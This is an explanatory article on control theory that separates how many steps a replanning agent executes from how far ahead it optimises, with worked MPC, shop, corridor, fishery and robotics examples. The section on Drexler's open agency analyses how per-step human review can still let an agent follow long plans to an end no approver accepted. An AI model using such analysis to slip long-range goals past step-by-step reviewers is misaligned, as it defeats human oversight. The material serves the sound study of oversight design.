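# Bounded commitment and bounded optimisation horizon in agents that replan

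## What is the difference between how much an agent commits to and how far ahead it optimises?

An agent that replans repeatedly observes its situation, makes a plan, and carries out some of it before observing again. Robots, computer-controlled chemical plants, and people at most tasks work this way. A designer can limit how much of a plan the agent carries out before it plans again, and how much of the future counts when it chooses the plan. These limits are easy to confuse because "short-term" can describe either one. The distinction is clearest in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems over time.

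### The basic terms

The *state* is what an agent needs to know about the world at one moment to predict what its actions will do. In a simple model of a car, it is the car's position and heading. A *step* is one action, the smallest unit the agent executes, such as a slight turn of the wheel. The *objective* is the quantity the agent tries to maximise when it plans, or the cost it tries to minimise. Control engineers usually write costs and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) write rewards, but changing the sign converts one into the other.

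A *plan* is a sequence of steps that the agent chooses as a whole. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, expresses this mathematically by stacking all the steps into one long vector and having the optimiser search for the best vector. The first step of the plan is therefore the one that works best with the later steps, which need not be the step that would be best on its own.

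The *optimisation horizon*, N, is the number of future steps whose results count when the agent chooses its plan. The *commitment length*, m, is the number of steps it executes before it plans again. A *cycle* is one round of observing, planning and executing, plus a review if there is one.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Planning Horizon*, sorts agents by how far they look ahead. A dog that comes when called acts for a reward seconds away, but plausibly not for one months away, whereas people work now for a holiday next year. Some agents look ahead a fixed number of steps. Others plan until they reach a destination, without knowing how many steps that will take, and a few, such as the balancing module of a legged robot, plan as if they will go on forever. An agent that looks only one step ahead is "greedy or myopic". *Myopic optimisation*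 here means choosing or training actions on immediate reward only. The textbook's scale measures only N, how far ahead an agent looks, so the dog and the person working for a holiday would keep their places on it even if both reconsidered every second.

### One cycle of receding-horizon control

The standard engineering method for agents that replan is *model predictive control*, or receding-horizon control. According to IEEE's *Predictive Control*, the process industries developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for oil refineries, where dozens of variables interact and each has limits. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that chemical processes change slowly, so the computers of the time could finish the calculation soon enough. Robots now repeat the calculation tens or hundreds of times a second.

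A cycle goes as follows:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model of the system to predict where different sequences of N steps would lead, and find the sequence with the lowest total cost.
3. Execute the first m steps of that sequence and discard the rest. In the textbook version m is 1.
4. Measure the state again, move the horizon forward by m steps, and plan afresh.

*MPC Part I* (Jones, Borrelli and Morari, 2015), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a racing driver who wants the fastest lap without hitting anyone. The driver plans a whole path, takes the first action on it, and then replans, because there may be a car round the corner that the first plan could not have included. An ordinary driver does something similar. She looks a few hundred metres down the road, sees a lorry pulling out, turns the wheel a few degrees, and looks again a moment later. She commits to only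 a small action at a time but optimises over a long horizon, so what she sees at the far end of the road affects how she steers now.

Gammelli and colleagues describe the opposite fault, in which a controller with too short a horizon drives a car towards an obstacle at speed and brakes too late to stop. Such a controller may replan just as often as the careful driver does.

In symbols, writing x for the state and u for a step, the problem in the second stage of the cycle is

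$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;\; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \;+\; V_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \qquad x_0=\text{the state just measured.}$$

*Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017), a standard text of the field, gives this form but also limits which states and steps are permitted. The function f is the model, which predicts the next state from the current state and step. The *stage cost* ℓ assigns a penalty to each state and step along the way, for instance for being far from the target or using fuel. The optional last term, V_f, is the *terminal value*, a score for the state at the end of the horizon that stands in for everything that comes after it.

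The horizon N sets how many steps the agent optimises, how many stage costs it adds up, and at which state it applies the terminal value. After solving this optimisation problem, the agent executes the first m steps, u₀ to u₍m−1₎, and discards the rest. The commitment length m can be anywhere from 1 to N and does not appear in the problem itself.

In the quadrotor that Gammelli and colleagues describe, a planner produces a new trajectory about ten times a second, while the flight controller that follows it often runs around 200 times a second. If each controller command counts as a step, the drone takes roughly twenty steps under each plan, so m is well above 1.

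The horizon N is finite mostly because of limits on computation. Rawlings and colleagues write that the best-behaved controller would minimise cost over an infinite future, but that nobody can solve this problem in its full generality with present methods. Engineers often use the terminal value to make up for some of what a finite N leaves out. The ideal choice for it is the *value function*, which gives for each state the total future reward obtainable from it (or, with costs, the lowest total future cost). *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) notes that stage costs evaluate the trajectory only locally, and that the more accurate the terminal cost is, the shorter the horizon can be without loss of performance. An agent with a small N may therefore still take the distant future into account, because a good terminal value summarises it in a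 single number.

The engineering term "control horizon" is easily confused with m, the number of steps an agent executes before it plans again. Rawlings and colleagues use it for N itself. In a process-control textbook chapter also titled *Model Predictive Control*, it is the number of moves the controller optimises before it assumes a constant input for the rest of a longer prediction. The tutorial *Model Predictive Control using MATLAB* (2023) defines it as the window over which the controller optimises its input, normally no longer than N. None of these definitions matches m, so "commitment length" is a clearer name for it.

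### Receding horizons, shrinking horizons and plans made once

A *receding horizon* has a fixed length and moves forward with every cycle, so the agent never reaches its end. Someone keeping a house warm through the winter has this kind of horizon. A *shrinking horizon* ends at a fixed date, so each cycle has fewer steps left. Someone packing for a noon train has an hour to plan for at eleven and ten minutes at ten to twelve. Both of these people replan, but an agent can also make its plan once and execute it to the end without observing again, which control engineers call *open-loop* control. In that case m equals N and there is a single cycle.

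Rawlings and colleagues work through an example that separates the three cases well and is small enough to check by hand. The state is a single number x, which the agent wants near zero. Each step adds u to x, where u must lie between −1 and 1. The stage cost is ½(x² + u²), which penalises both distance from zero and large moves. The terminal cost is ½x², and N is 2. When the limit on u does not affect the solution, the best plan is a first step of −3x/5 and a second step of −x/5.

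Starting from x = 1, the agent plans to move by −0.6 and then by −0.2, which would take the state to 0.4 and then to 0.2. Suppose it executes the first move. The table gives its second move under each scheme, first if the state reaches 0.4 as predicted, and then if a disturbance leaves it at 0.8.

| Scheme | Steps in the horizon at the second cycle | Second step from 0.4 | Second step from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
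| Plan made once | none, the agent does not replan | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Shrinking horizon | 1 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Receding horizon | 2 | −0.24 | −0.48 |

The agent with the single plan moves by −0.20 wherever it is, because it never finds out about the disturbance. The other two agents correct for it, which is the usual reason for replanning.

The middle column shows what happens with no disturbance. The shrinking-horizon agent replans and arrives at the step it had already planned. This follows from the *principle of optimality*. Gammelli and colleagues state that the tail of an optimal sequence is itself optimal for the part of the problem that remains, so replanning confirms the old plan if the model is right and the end date doesn't change. The receding-horizon agent changes its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. By the second cycle its horizon includes a step that was outside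 the first calculation, and this makes a slightly larger move worthwhile. After this move the shrinking-horizon agent has finished, while the receding-horizon agent again has two steps ahead of it, as it does at the start of every cycle.

The agent revises its plan from cycle to cycle, but its objective stays the same. Gammelli and colleagues observe that virtually all practical uses of optimal control end up with a receding horizon, including those that start from a precomputed trajectory, because the controller keeps re-optimising as new measurements come in.

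### Small steps as a way of organising AI work

The distinction matters for AI because some proposals for using very capable systems rely on small steps with review between them. *The Open Agency Model*, by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, describes this pattern most fully. In an "open agency", people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models return a variety of plans, most of which go unused. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one. Task-oriented agents then carry it out in small increments, with schedules and budgets, while separate monitors evaluate the results and guide revisions of the plan. Drexler contrasts this with the familiar picture of a single agent that has its own goals and makes and carries out its own, possibly secret, plans. He has large jobs in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler stresses that he is describing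 roles rather than the systems that fill them, so an arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of them. A related draft by davidad, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, has since been replaced by his Safeguarded AI programme, which he still regards as an open agency architecture.

In control terms, this is a receding-horizon arrangement with an added *approver*, a person or system that accepts or rejects a proposed step or plan. The increments between reviews set the commitment length, and the plan for the factory sets the horizon, which may be years. Drexler's bounded tasks also have limits on time and money. A limit on the total used or changed over all cycles, rather than in each step, is a *cumulative budget*. Whether such a budget would restrain an agent from seeking power does not depend on how small the steps are.

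One might further infer, though Drexler does not, that an agent allowed only small steps has only short plans. An agent that must stop for review after each step cannot count on the approver to accept the next one, so a long plan might seem of little use to it. An agent whose assignment ends at the next review might have nothing further to aim at. If the inference holds, an approver who has checked the current step has checked nearly everything that needs checking, and capping m would be an easy way to cap N. If it fails, the approver could accept every step on its merits and still arrive at an *unapproved end*, a state of affairs that the approver never accepted as a whole.

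In a refinery controller, an engineer sets both how many steps the controller commits to and how many steps ahead it optimises. No one sets the optimisation horizon of a trained language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment how far ahead it optimises when it produces one step at a time.

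## Does executing one step at a time make an agent plan only one step ahead?

No, a replanning agent chooses the whole sequence of steps that it expects to do best, takes the first step, and only then discards the rest. A reward at the far end of the horizon can therefore decide what the agent does now.

### Why replanning usually returns the same plan

The principle of optimality, which explained why the shrinking-horizon agent kept to its old plan, comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, write it as an equation:

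$$V_N(x)=\min_{u}\,\{\,\ell(x,u)+V_{N-1}(f(x,u))\,\}$$

Here V_N(x) is the lowest total cost the agent can achieve over N steps from state x. If N is 10, the agent chooses only a single step u on the right-hand side, but the second term is the lowest cost of the following nine steps from the state u leads to. An agent that solves the equation for one step therefore solves the same problem as an agent that plans all ten steps at once, and chooses the same first step.

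The frequency of replanning then makes no difference, which can be shown by contradiction. Suppose an agent has executed the first step of its best ten-step plan and, on replanning, finds a better way to complete the other nine. Combining the first step with that better ending would have produced a better ten-step plan at the outset, which contradicts the assumption that the original plan was the best. So no better ending exists, and replanning returns the original one. The same argument applies after each later step. An agent with m = 1 therefore takes the same ten steps as an agent with m = 10, but does more computation.

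The argument requires an accurate model, a fixed end date and an objective that stays the same. *Control of discrete-time nonlinear systems via finite-step control Lyapunov functions* (2019) applies the argument to a controller that executes several steps in a row and to a variant that re-solves the remaining problem after each step. Without disturbances, the two produce the same solution.

Ties are a small exception. If two ways to finish are equally good, the agent may plan one and switch to the other when it replans. This might change its path, but the overall result is just as good. Often the agent's first steps break the tie. For example, once someone has started around a lake on the left, the left route is shorter than the right.

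### A shop assistant that decides one day at a time

An assistant orders stock for a shop. Each day is one step, on which it can either reorder as usual, which earns 1, or sign one of three supply contracts, which earns 0 that day. Once it has signed all three, the shop earns 5 a day.

Take an optimisation horizon of three days. Reordering throughout earns 3. Signing all three contracts earns 0, because the better income begins on day 4 and the assistant doesn't count day 4. Signing only one or two gives up a day's income each time and gets nothing for it. So the assistant reorders. The next morning it has three new days ahead of it and no contracts, which is the same problem as before, and it reorders again. It goes on like this for ever. (Renewing a short horizon does carry an agent further in some other problems.)

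With a four-day horizon, signing on days 1 to 3 earns 5 on day 4, while reordering every day earns 4, so the assistant signs.

If m is 4, the assistant carries out this whole plan before it thinks again. If m is 1, it reconsiders every morning, with these results:

| Morning | Contracts signed so far | Best plan for the next four days | Total | Total if it only reorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 | sign, sign, sign, earn 5 | 5 | 4 |
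| Day 2 | 1 | sign, sign, earn 5, earn 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Day 3 | 2 | sign, earn 5, earn 5, earn 5 | 15 | 4 |

The assistant never has a reason to stop. With a commitment length of m = 2 it reconsiders on day 3, and with m = 3 on day 4, but neither changes anything. It signs on days 1, 2 and 3 for all four commitment lengths. With a horizon of three days, it reorders on each of those days whether m is 1, 2 or 3.

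The horizon in the table recedes by a day each morning, which makes the contracts look even better. But the assistant would keep to its plan even if the shop were closing for good after day 4. On day 2 it would have three days left and one contract signed. Signing the other two would earn 5, while reordering would earn 3. The assistant that reordered forever also had three days in view, but it had not yet signed a contract.

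An owner who watched only day 1 would see the assistant give up a day's income for a signature, even though it could reconsider its plan the next day. An assistant that looked only one day ahead would compare that day's income of 1 with 0 and reorder.

### How close does a one-step agent come to the best possible plan?

The shop example assumes exact knowledge and no disturbances. Control theorists have proved results for broad classes of systems in which the number of steps an agent looks ahead, N, and the number it executes before replanning, m, vary separately. Grüne, Pannek, Seehafer and Worthmann asked how much an agent loses by looking only N steps ahead and executing m of them at a time. They measured the loss against V∞, the lowest cost achievable by optimising over the infinite future.

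They express the answer as an index α(N,m). If α is positive, the replanning agent's actual cost over an infinite future is at most V∞/α. An α of 1 means that the agent does as well as possible, and an α of 0.5 means that its cost is at most twice the minimum. If α is zero or less, the theorem does not bound the cost or guarantee that the agent reaches its target.

No controller can do well with a machine that doesn't respond, so Grüne and colleagues assume that from any state, some way of acting brings the cost down at a known rate. In the exponential version, the cost n steps ahead is at most Cσⁿ times the smallest cost possible at the present step. The constant C, which is at least 1, allows the cost to rise at first, as when a driver must reverse before parking. The constant σ, between 0 and 1, is the rate of decay. Such a way of acting must exist, but the agent doesn't need to know it.

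Adding up these costs over i steps gives a bound on the lowest i-step cost, as a multiple of the smallest present cost:

$$\gamma_i=C\,(1+\sigma+\sigma^2+\dots+\sigma^{i-1})$$

Theorem 5.4 of their paper then gives the index as a long fraction, which two abbreviations make much shorter. Let p be the product of the fractions (γᵢ−1)/γᵢ for i from m+1 to N, and let q be the same product for i from N−m+1 to N. With no extra weight on the last step of the horizon, the index is

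$$\alpha(N,m)=1-\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For a numerical example, take C = 2 and σ = ½. The relevant values for N = 6 and m = 3 are γ₄ = 3.75, γ₅ = 3.875 and γ₆ = 3.9375. Both p and q come to 0.406, and α is 0.53. The same calculation for other lengths gives this table:

| Optimisation horizon N | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = N/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.48 | −0.21 | −0.48 | −0.21 |
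| 6 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

An agent that executes one step at a time can still come within 12 per cent of the minimum cost over the infinite future if it plans far enough ahead. The column for m = 1 shows how the guarantee depends on the planning horizon N. At N = 4 there is no guarantee. The agent's cost is at most 3.4 times the minimum at N = 6, 1.6 times at N = 8, and 1.12 times at N = 12.

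Grüne and colleagues prove in general that, for any fixed m, α approaches 1 as N grows. The short form of the index shows why. The term p has N−m factors, each below 1 by some margin, so it shrinks towards zero as N grows, while q has only m factors and stays bounded away from 1.

The commitment length m also affects the index α. In the exponential case, α rises or stays level as m goes from 1 to half of N, then comes down symmetrically, so that α(N,m) equals α(N,N−m). An agent that executes one step of eight therefore has the same guarantee as one that executes seven of eight. If C is 1, so that there is no overshoot, α is 1−σᴺ for every m. The rise towards the middle fails for some systems that can reach their target in a fixed number of steps, and Grüne and colleagues give two counterexamples.

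A shorter paper with the same title, by Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), quantifies the trade-off. With C = 3 and σ = ⅔, a horizon of 12 steps is enough to guarantee that the system will settle if the designer picks the best m, but m = 1 requires a horizon of 18. A designer who wants the same guarantee with one-step commitments therefore has to let the agent look further ahead.

Part of the advantage of a larger m, however, comes from the test used in the proof. For m = 1, the agent's predicted cost must fall sufficiently after every step, whereas for m = 2 it must do so only over each pair of steps. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, show the difference on a small linear system with N = 3, started from 128 points on a circle. The one-step test failed for some of these points, although typical trajectories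 ran quickly to the target. When they applied the test to every second step instead, all the points passed, even though the controller still replanned after each step.

The index is also a worst-case bound for a whole class of systems, so individual systems can behave differently. For a model of an arm and rotor on a platform, with N = 13, Grüne and colleagues found that a slightly larger m hardly improved the index, and the controller's actual cost rose as m increased. By contrast, for an inverted pendulum on a cart, with a horizon of 70 steps (3.5 seconds), the 2012 paper reports no guarantee for any m up to 11, a guarantee from 12 to 47, and a rapid decline beyond that, which may come from numerical trouble. For m = 1, however, the bound is tight, in that whenever the index is negative, the controller fails to stabilise some system in the class.

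Grüne and colleagues varied m because networked control systems sometimes lose messages from the controller to the machine. To handle this, the controller can send a whole sequence of steps each time, and the machine works through the latest sequence until another arrives. The commitment length then depends on the network and changes unpredictably from cycle to cycle. Grüne and colleagues prove that, for exponentially controllable systems, stability under every such pattern of commitment lengths up to N−1 steps requires no conditions beyond those for m = 1. The machine settles at the same target whether messages arrive at every step or only occasionally.

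More recent work tightens the comparison for agents that execute one step per cycle. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, divide the horizon into N ordinary steps and a tail of M further steps whose costs they multiply by a weight λ. (The tail does the work of a terminal value.) When λ is large enough, they prove that within a certain region of starting states

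$$V_\infty(x)\;\le\;\text{cost actually incurred}\;\le\;\lambda\,V_\infty(x)$$

In the numerical example, the horizon is 10 ordinary steps plus a tail of 6, and the smallest permitted λ is 1.3144. With that λ, the controller executes one of the sixteen steps and then replans, and its total objective value over an infinite future is at most about 31 per cent above the minimum. Raising λ enlarges the region that the proof covers but loosens this bound. At λ = 10,000, the largest value in the example, the bound means very little, though the proof that the system settles still holds.

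### What a short commitment does achieve

The principle of optimality assumes an accurate model and no disturbances. Real machines have inexact models and face disturbances, so a small m is useful. In a simulation of a disturbed system in *Control of discrete-time nonlinear systems via finite-step control Lyapunov functions*, re-solving the remaining problem after every step cut the largest deviation of one variable after the initial phase by about 37 per cent, from 0.615 to 0.387.

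The same applies to the shop. Suppose the third supplier goes out of business on the morning of day 2. An assistant with m = 1 drops the plan and goes back to reordering, having lost one day's income. An assistant with m = 3 signs a useless second contract, then spends day 3 trying to sign with the closed supplier.

The results on α give a reason to commit for longer. In an example from *Predictive Control Algorithms* (2014), a controller with a constant short commitment needs an optimisation horizon of 0.45 time units for its guarantee, while one that may extend its commitment to four intervals needs only 0.25. But longer commitments leave the machine without correction for longer, and Grüne and colleagues warn that this can endanger stability when the model is wrong. Pannek and Worthmann therefore let the controller rely on a longer commitment for its guarantee, and look for conditions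 under which it may replan sooner without losing that guarantee.

A short commitment also gives an approver more chances to intervene, and the risk of refusal might still discourage long plans. We can use the shop to check how strong this effect is.

Suppose the owner reviews each proposed signature and allows it with probability a. If she refuses, the assistant reorders that day and earns 1. The assistant looks four days ahead and knows a. We can work backwards from day 3, when two contracts have been signed and proposing the last one is worth 5a + 2(1−a), or 2 + 3a. On day 2, with one signed, proposing the second is worth a(2 + 3a) + 3(1−a), or 3 − a + 3a². The assistant will propose the first contract on day 1 if 3 − a + 3a² exceeds the 4 it could earn by reordering on all four days, which requires a to be above about 0.77.

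So the assistant does give up its three-day plan if the owner is strict enough. But if its horizon is five days instead of four, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.39, and the assistant starts on the contracts even though it expects the owner to refuse more often than not. The chance of refusal discourages the long plan, so an approver who reviews every step but lets nearly all of them through has hardly any effect on how far ahead the agent benefits from planning. This would change if the assistant's objective stopped at the next review, because the assistant would then have no use for later income. In that case the designer would have limited N as well as m.

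### Robots that execute part of a plan

Many robotics experiments vary m and keep everything else the same. Many current robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of these networks predict a block of future actions at once. The robot executes some of the block, takes a new picture, and predicts again. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) calls the length of the block the prediction horizon and the length of the executed part the execution horizon, which is m.

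*Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) traces the practice to ACT, a system that predicted its blocks with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Diffusion Policy (2023) built on it by starting with a block of random noise and refining the noise in stages into a usable sequence of actions. It executed a fixed part of each block and then predicted a new one, as a receding-horizon controller does.

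Unlike the controllers in the previous sections, these networks learn by imitating human demonstrations and do not search for the sequence with the lowest cost. The length of the predicted block is therefore not strictly an optimisation horizon, but the experiments can still show what happens when a robot executes more or less of the same prediction.

*PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one such comparison on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, using a network that predicts 50 actions at a time. The robot succeeded in 48.8 per cent of attempts when it executed 5 of those actions before predicting again, 57.8 per cent when it executed 25, and 53.4 per cent when it executed all 50. The results varied widely between tasks. When putting bottles away, the robot succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts with 5 actions and 79.3 per cent with 25. When stacking bowls, it did best with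 the shortest commitment, by a fraction of a percentage point.

The three settings would perform equally if replanning always returned the old plan, but the principle of optimality doesn't apply here because the network has no exact optimum to return to. A person can reach round a cup from the left or the right, and a network trained on both kinds of demonstration may predict one and then, moments later, the other. A robot that switches between them every few actions can fail to do either. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) models this as a balance between two errors. One arises at the joins between blocks and favours long commitments when the training data are varied. The other grows within a block as the prediction drifts away from what actually happens, and it favours short commitments. The analysis implies that performance peaks at a single commitment length, but this can't be true of every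 task. Nie and colleagues found two peaks in a bell-clicking task, near 6 and 35 actions, with a drop of almost 40 points between them.

The delay while the network computes is another possible reason for long commitments, but *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) finds that very short commitments tend to do worse even for robots with no delay. One explanation it discusses is that a demonstrator's next move may depend on more than the present scene, for instance because the demonstrator sometimes pauses. A robot that sees only the current picture can't tell whether a pause has just begun or should be over. If it executes a longer block of actions, that block includes the end of the pause.

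Long blocks can also lower success, and two other studies show how much the result depends on when the robot replans. In a navigation task, *Cognitive-Horizon Action Chunking* (2026) reports that switching from the model's native execution to fixed blocks of five actions lowered success from 30.6 to 21.4 per cent. Most of the loss came at the moment of stopping, and a correction there raised success to 29.4 per cent without extra calls to the model. On three tasks with physical robots, *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) compares fixed commitments with a method that adjusts how much of each block the robot executes before replanning. Fixed commitments of 10 and 30 actions succeeded in 41.1 and 40.0 per cent of attempts, and the adaptive method in 74.4 per cent. With the adaptive method, the robot replanned about 13 times per attempt, hardly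 more than with the fixed commitment of 30.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that fix the number of actions executed and vary the number predicted. Nie and colleagues trained versions of their network to predict 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 actions and had the robot execute the first 10 each time. On six tasks, success rose from 57.2 per cent with the shortest prediction to 77.9 per cent with the longest, even though the robot discarded the last 40 of every 50 actions predicted. Their explanation is that a network trained on longer stretches of a demonstration learns how the movement develops, and that the first ten actions reflect this because the network predicts them together with the rest.

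*Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) reports a smaller effect of the same kind, on tasks that the robot nearly always completed. The robot executed 5 actions per cycle, and lengthening the prediction from 10 to 30 actions raised average success only from 97.1 to 97.7 per cent. Most of that gain came from the longest tasks, where success rose from 92.4 to 95.4 per cent.

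## What happens when a short horizon is renewed every cycle?

A short horizon that moves forward every cycle does not act as a deadline. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor, 100 cells from the exit. It can step forward, step back or stay put, and each action incurs a penalty equal to the number of cells then remaining. The agent plans two actions ahead and executes one before replanning, so N is 2 and m is 1.

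An agent starts 100 cells from an exit and plans two steps ahead, minimising the sum of its distances from the exit after each step. On the first cycle, the sum is 99 + 98 = 197 if it walks forward and 200 if it stays put, so it takes one step forward. It then plans again, comparing 98 + 97 = 195 with 198. It reaches the exit after 100 cycles, although the exit was beyond its horizon until it was two cells away. If the two steps had been a deadline, the agent would have stopped with 98 cells to go.

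The shop assistant with a three-day horizon never signs a contract, no matter how many mornings it replans, because a contract costs three days' income before it earns anything. In the corridor, by contrast, every step forward brings an immediate benefit.

A heavy door halfway down the corridor creates the same problem. Suppose the agent has 50 cells to go and must push for two steps to open the door, and each push costs 1 more than standing still. Over three steps, opening the door and walking through costs 51 + 51 + 49 = 151, while waiting costs 150. Over four steps, opening the door costs 199 and waiting costs 200. An agent with N = 3 therefore stands at the door for ever, while one with N = 4 opens it and walks the other 50 cells. The horizon N limits how long the agent will accept a higher cost for a later gain, but not how far it can get when progress lowers the total cost within each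 horizon.

### The turnpike property

Many tasks, such as running a fishery or a refinery, have no natural end, and the aim is to find the best way of operating and keep to it. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) explain in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* that optimal plans for such tasks often approach the same best *steady state* (a state the agent can hold by repeating the same step), even when their starting points and horizons differ. The plans stay near this state for most of their length and may leave it towards the end.

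The name "turnpike" comes from a 1958 economics book by Dorfman and colleagues, who compared such plans to a long drive. If the journey is long enough, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if that adds some distance at either end. The time a plan spends away from the steady state has an upper limit that does not depend on the horizon, so lengthening the plan mostly adds time near the steady state, in the middle.

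In the strongest version of the property, the distance between the state at step t of a plan and the best steady state x̄ satisfies

$$\|x_t-\bar x\|\;\le\; C\,(\rho^{\,t}+\rho^{\,N-t})$$

for some constant C and some ρ between 0 and 1. The first term is the effect of the starting point, which fades as the plan goes on. The second is the effect of the plan's end, which is tiny at first and grows as the end approaches. With ρ = ½ and N = 20, the end adds only about C/500,000 to the bound after the first step.

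Faulwasser and Grüne's main example is a fishery. The state x is the density of fish, and u is the fishing rate, which can be set from 0 to 5. The density changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), so without fishing it settles at 5, the most the habitat can sustain. The cost per unit of time is x + 2u − 2xu. Profit is the negative of this cost, so it equals the 2xu earned from selling the catch, minus 2u for fishing and a charge of x on the fish density.

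To hold the density steady at x, the agent must fish at the rate 5 − x. Substituting this into the profit gives −2x² + 11x − 10, which is highest at a density of 2.75. At that density, the fishing rate is 2.25 and the profit is 5.125 per unit of time.

Faulwasser and Grüne plot the best plans for three starting densities and three horizons. Each plan uses only three fishing rates: none, 2.25 and the maximum of 5. The durations in the table follow from their equations.

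| Starting density | Length of plan | Getting to 2.75 | Holding 2.75 | Last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | no fishing for 0.48 | 0.29 | maximum fishing for 0.23 |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | no fishing for 0.04 | 0.83 | maximum fishing for 0.23 |
| 4.5 | 1.2 | maximum fishing for 0.14 | 0.83 | maximum fishing for 0.23 |

In the last stretch the density falls from 2.75 to 1.68, and profit jumps to 14.75 before dropping as fish become scarcer. This is the best way to finish because fish left at the end add nothing to the objective. An extra unit of density is worth about 1.27 in future profit while the plan holds the density at 2.75, and nothing at the end.

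How the plan ends depends on how the objective treats the final state. Faulwasser and Grüne also try a version that rewards a large final stock, and the best plan then ends by letting the stock grow. In another version, the final density must be exactly 3. The plan holds the density at 3.64, where the cost is lowest, and then moves it to 3.

### A renewed horizon compared with a deadline

Suppose two agents each start at a density of 2.75 and plan 1.0 time units ahead. The first executes its whole plan before making another. It fishes steadily for 0.77 units and then at the maximum rate for 0.23. Its next plan starts from a density of 1.68, so it closes the fishery for 0.18 units while the stock recovers, fishes steadily, and then fishes at the maximum rate again. From then on its profit averages 4.77 per unit of time.

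The second agent replans continually. Each of its plans also ends in overfishing, but the overfishing is always 0.77 units away. The agent fishes at 2.25 indefinitely and earns 5.125, about 8 per cent more than the first agent. Both agents look equally far ahead, and the second avoids depleting the stock only because it always replans before the overfishing begins.

Frequent replanning would not save the fish if the fishing licence expired on a fixed date. The horizon would then shrink, and by the principle of optimality the agent would keep its original plan each time it replanned. With 0.23 units left, it would start fishing at the maximum rate, just like an agent that never replans. A deadline used as a safeguard can therefore change behaviour before it takes effect.

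For a long task with a fixed end, Faulwasser and Grüne describe a controller that combines the two kinds of horizon. Its horizon recedes until it reaches the end of the task, then shrinks. An agent with a fishing licence for 10 units of time and a horizon of 1 would fish steadily for about 9.77 units and then run the stock down. Faulwasser and Grüne know of no rigorous analysis of this combination, but they expect the arguments for endless tasks to carry over.

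A renewed horizon can also be too short. At a density of 2.75, a fishing agent that looks less than 0.23 units ahead fishes at the maximum rate straight away, because the last stretch takes up its entire plan. According to the equations for an agent that replans continually, a horizon of 0.14 brings the density down to 2 and holds it there, for a profit of 4. With a horizon of 0.08, the density settles at 1.5 and the profit at 2. As the horizon approaches zero, the density approaches 1, where the agent loses 1 per unit of time. This agent never reaches the end of its horizon either, but it always acts as if fish will soon be worthless.

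### How average performance improves with the horizon

Grüne (2013), in *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints*, proved a general result about horizons that are long enough. His agent executes one step per cycle and uses no terminal value. Nobody tells it what the best steady state is. Over an infinite future, its average cost satisfies

$$\text{average cost per step}\;\le\;\ell(\bar x,\bar u)+\varepsilon(N-1),$$

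where the first term is the cost of the best steady state and the error ε shrinks to zero as N grows.

The main condition is *dissipativity*. An agent can often beat the best steady state for a while by using something up, as the fishing agent does in the last stretch. Dissipativity means that we can assign a value to whatever is being used up so that, once changes in that value are counted, no step does better than the best steady state and any step away from it does worse. The value must also be bounded, so that the agent can't draw on it for ever.

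In the fishery, one can value a stock of density x at 2x − 2 ln x. Profit plus the change in this value is then 5.125 − 2(x − 2.75)² per unit of time, whatever the fishing rate. This reaches its maximum of 5.125 only at a density of 2.75. Overfishing in the last stretch earns 0.93 more than steady fishing, but it reduces the value of the stock by 1.15.

Grüne's result also requires that the agent can approach the best steady state from any permitted state at a limited total extra cost, and that once nearby it can move between neighbouring states quickly and at low cost. Linear systems that the agent can fully control meet all of Grüne's conditions if the cost is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped), the limits on states and steps are convex, the permitted states are bounded, and the best steady state lies inside the limits.

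The proof starts from Bellman's equation, which gives the cost of each executed step as

$$\ell(x_k,u_k)=V_N(x_k)-V_{N-1}(x_{k+1}).$$

Summing the cycle costs over many cycles and regrouping the terms leaves V_N(x_k) − V_{N−1}(x_k) for each cycle, plus a leftover at each end that stops mattering in the long-run average. This difference is the extra cost of making the best plan from the same state one step longer. Because the plan passes close to the best steady state, the agent can insert the extra step there, at roughly the steady-state cost. Both plans have a last stretch, so its cost nearly cancels in the difference.

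Grüne illustrates the result with a state x that doubles at every step unless the agent applies a control u, so that x becomes 2x + u. The agent minimises u² while keeping x between −0.5 and 0.5. The best steady state is zero, where no control is needed. In his simulation with N = 5, every plan drifts to the upper limit at the end, while the actual state settles near zero.

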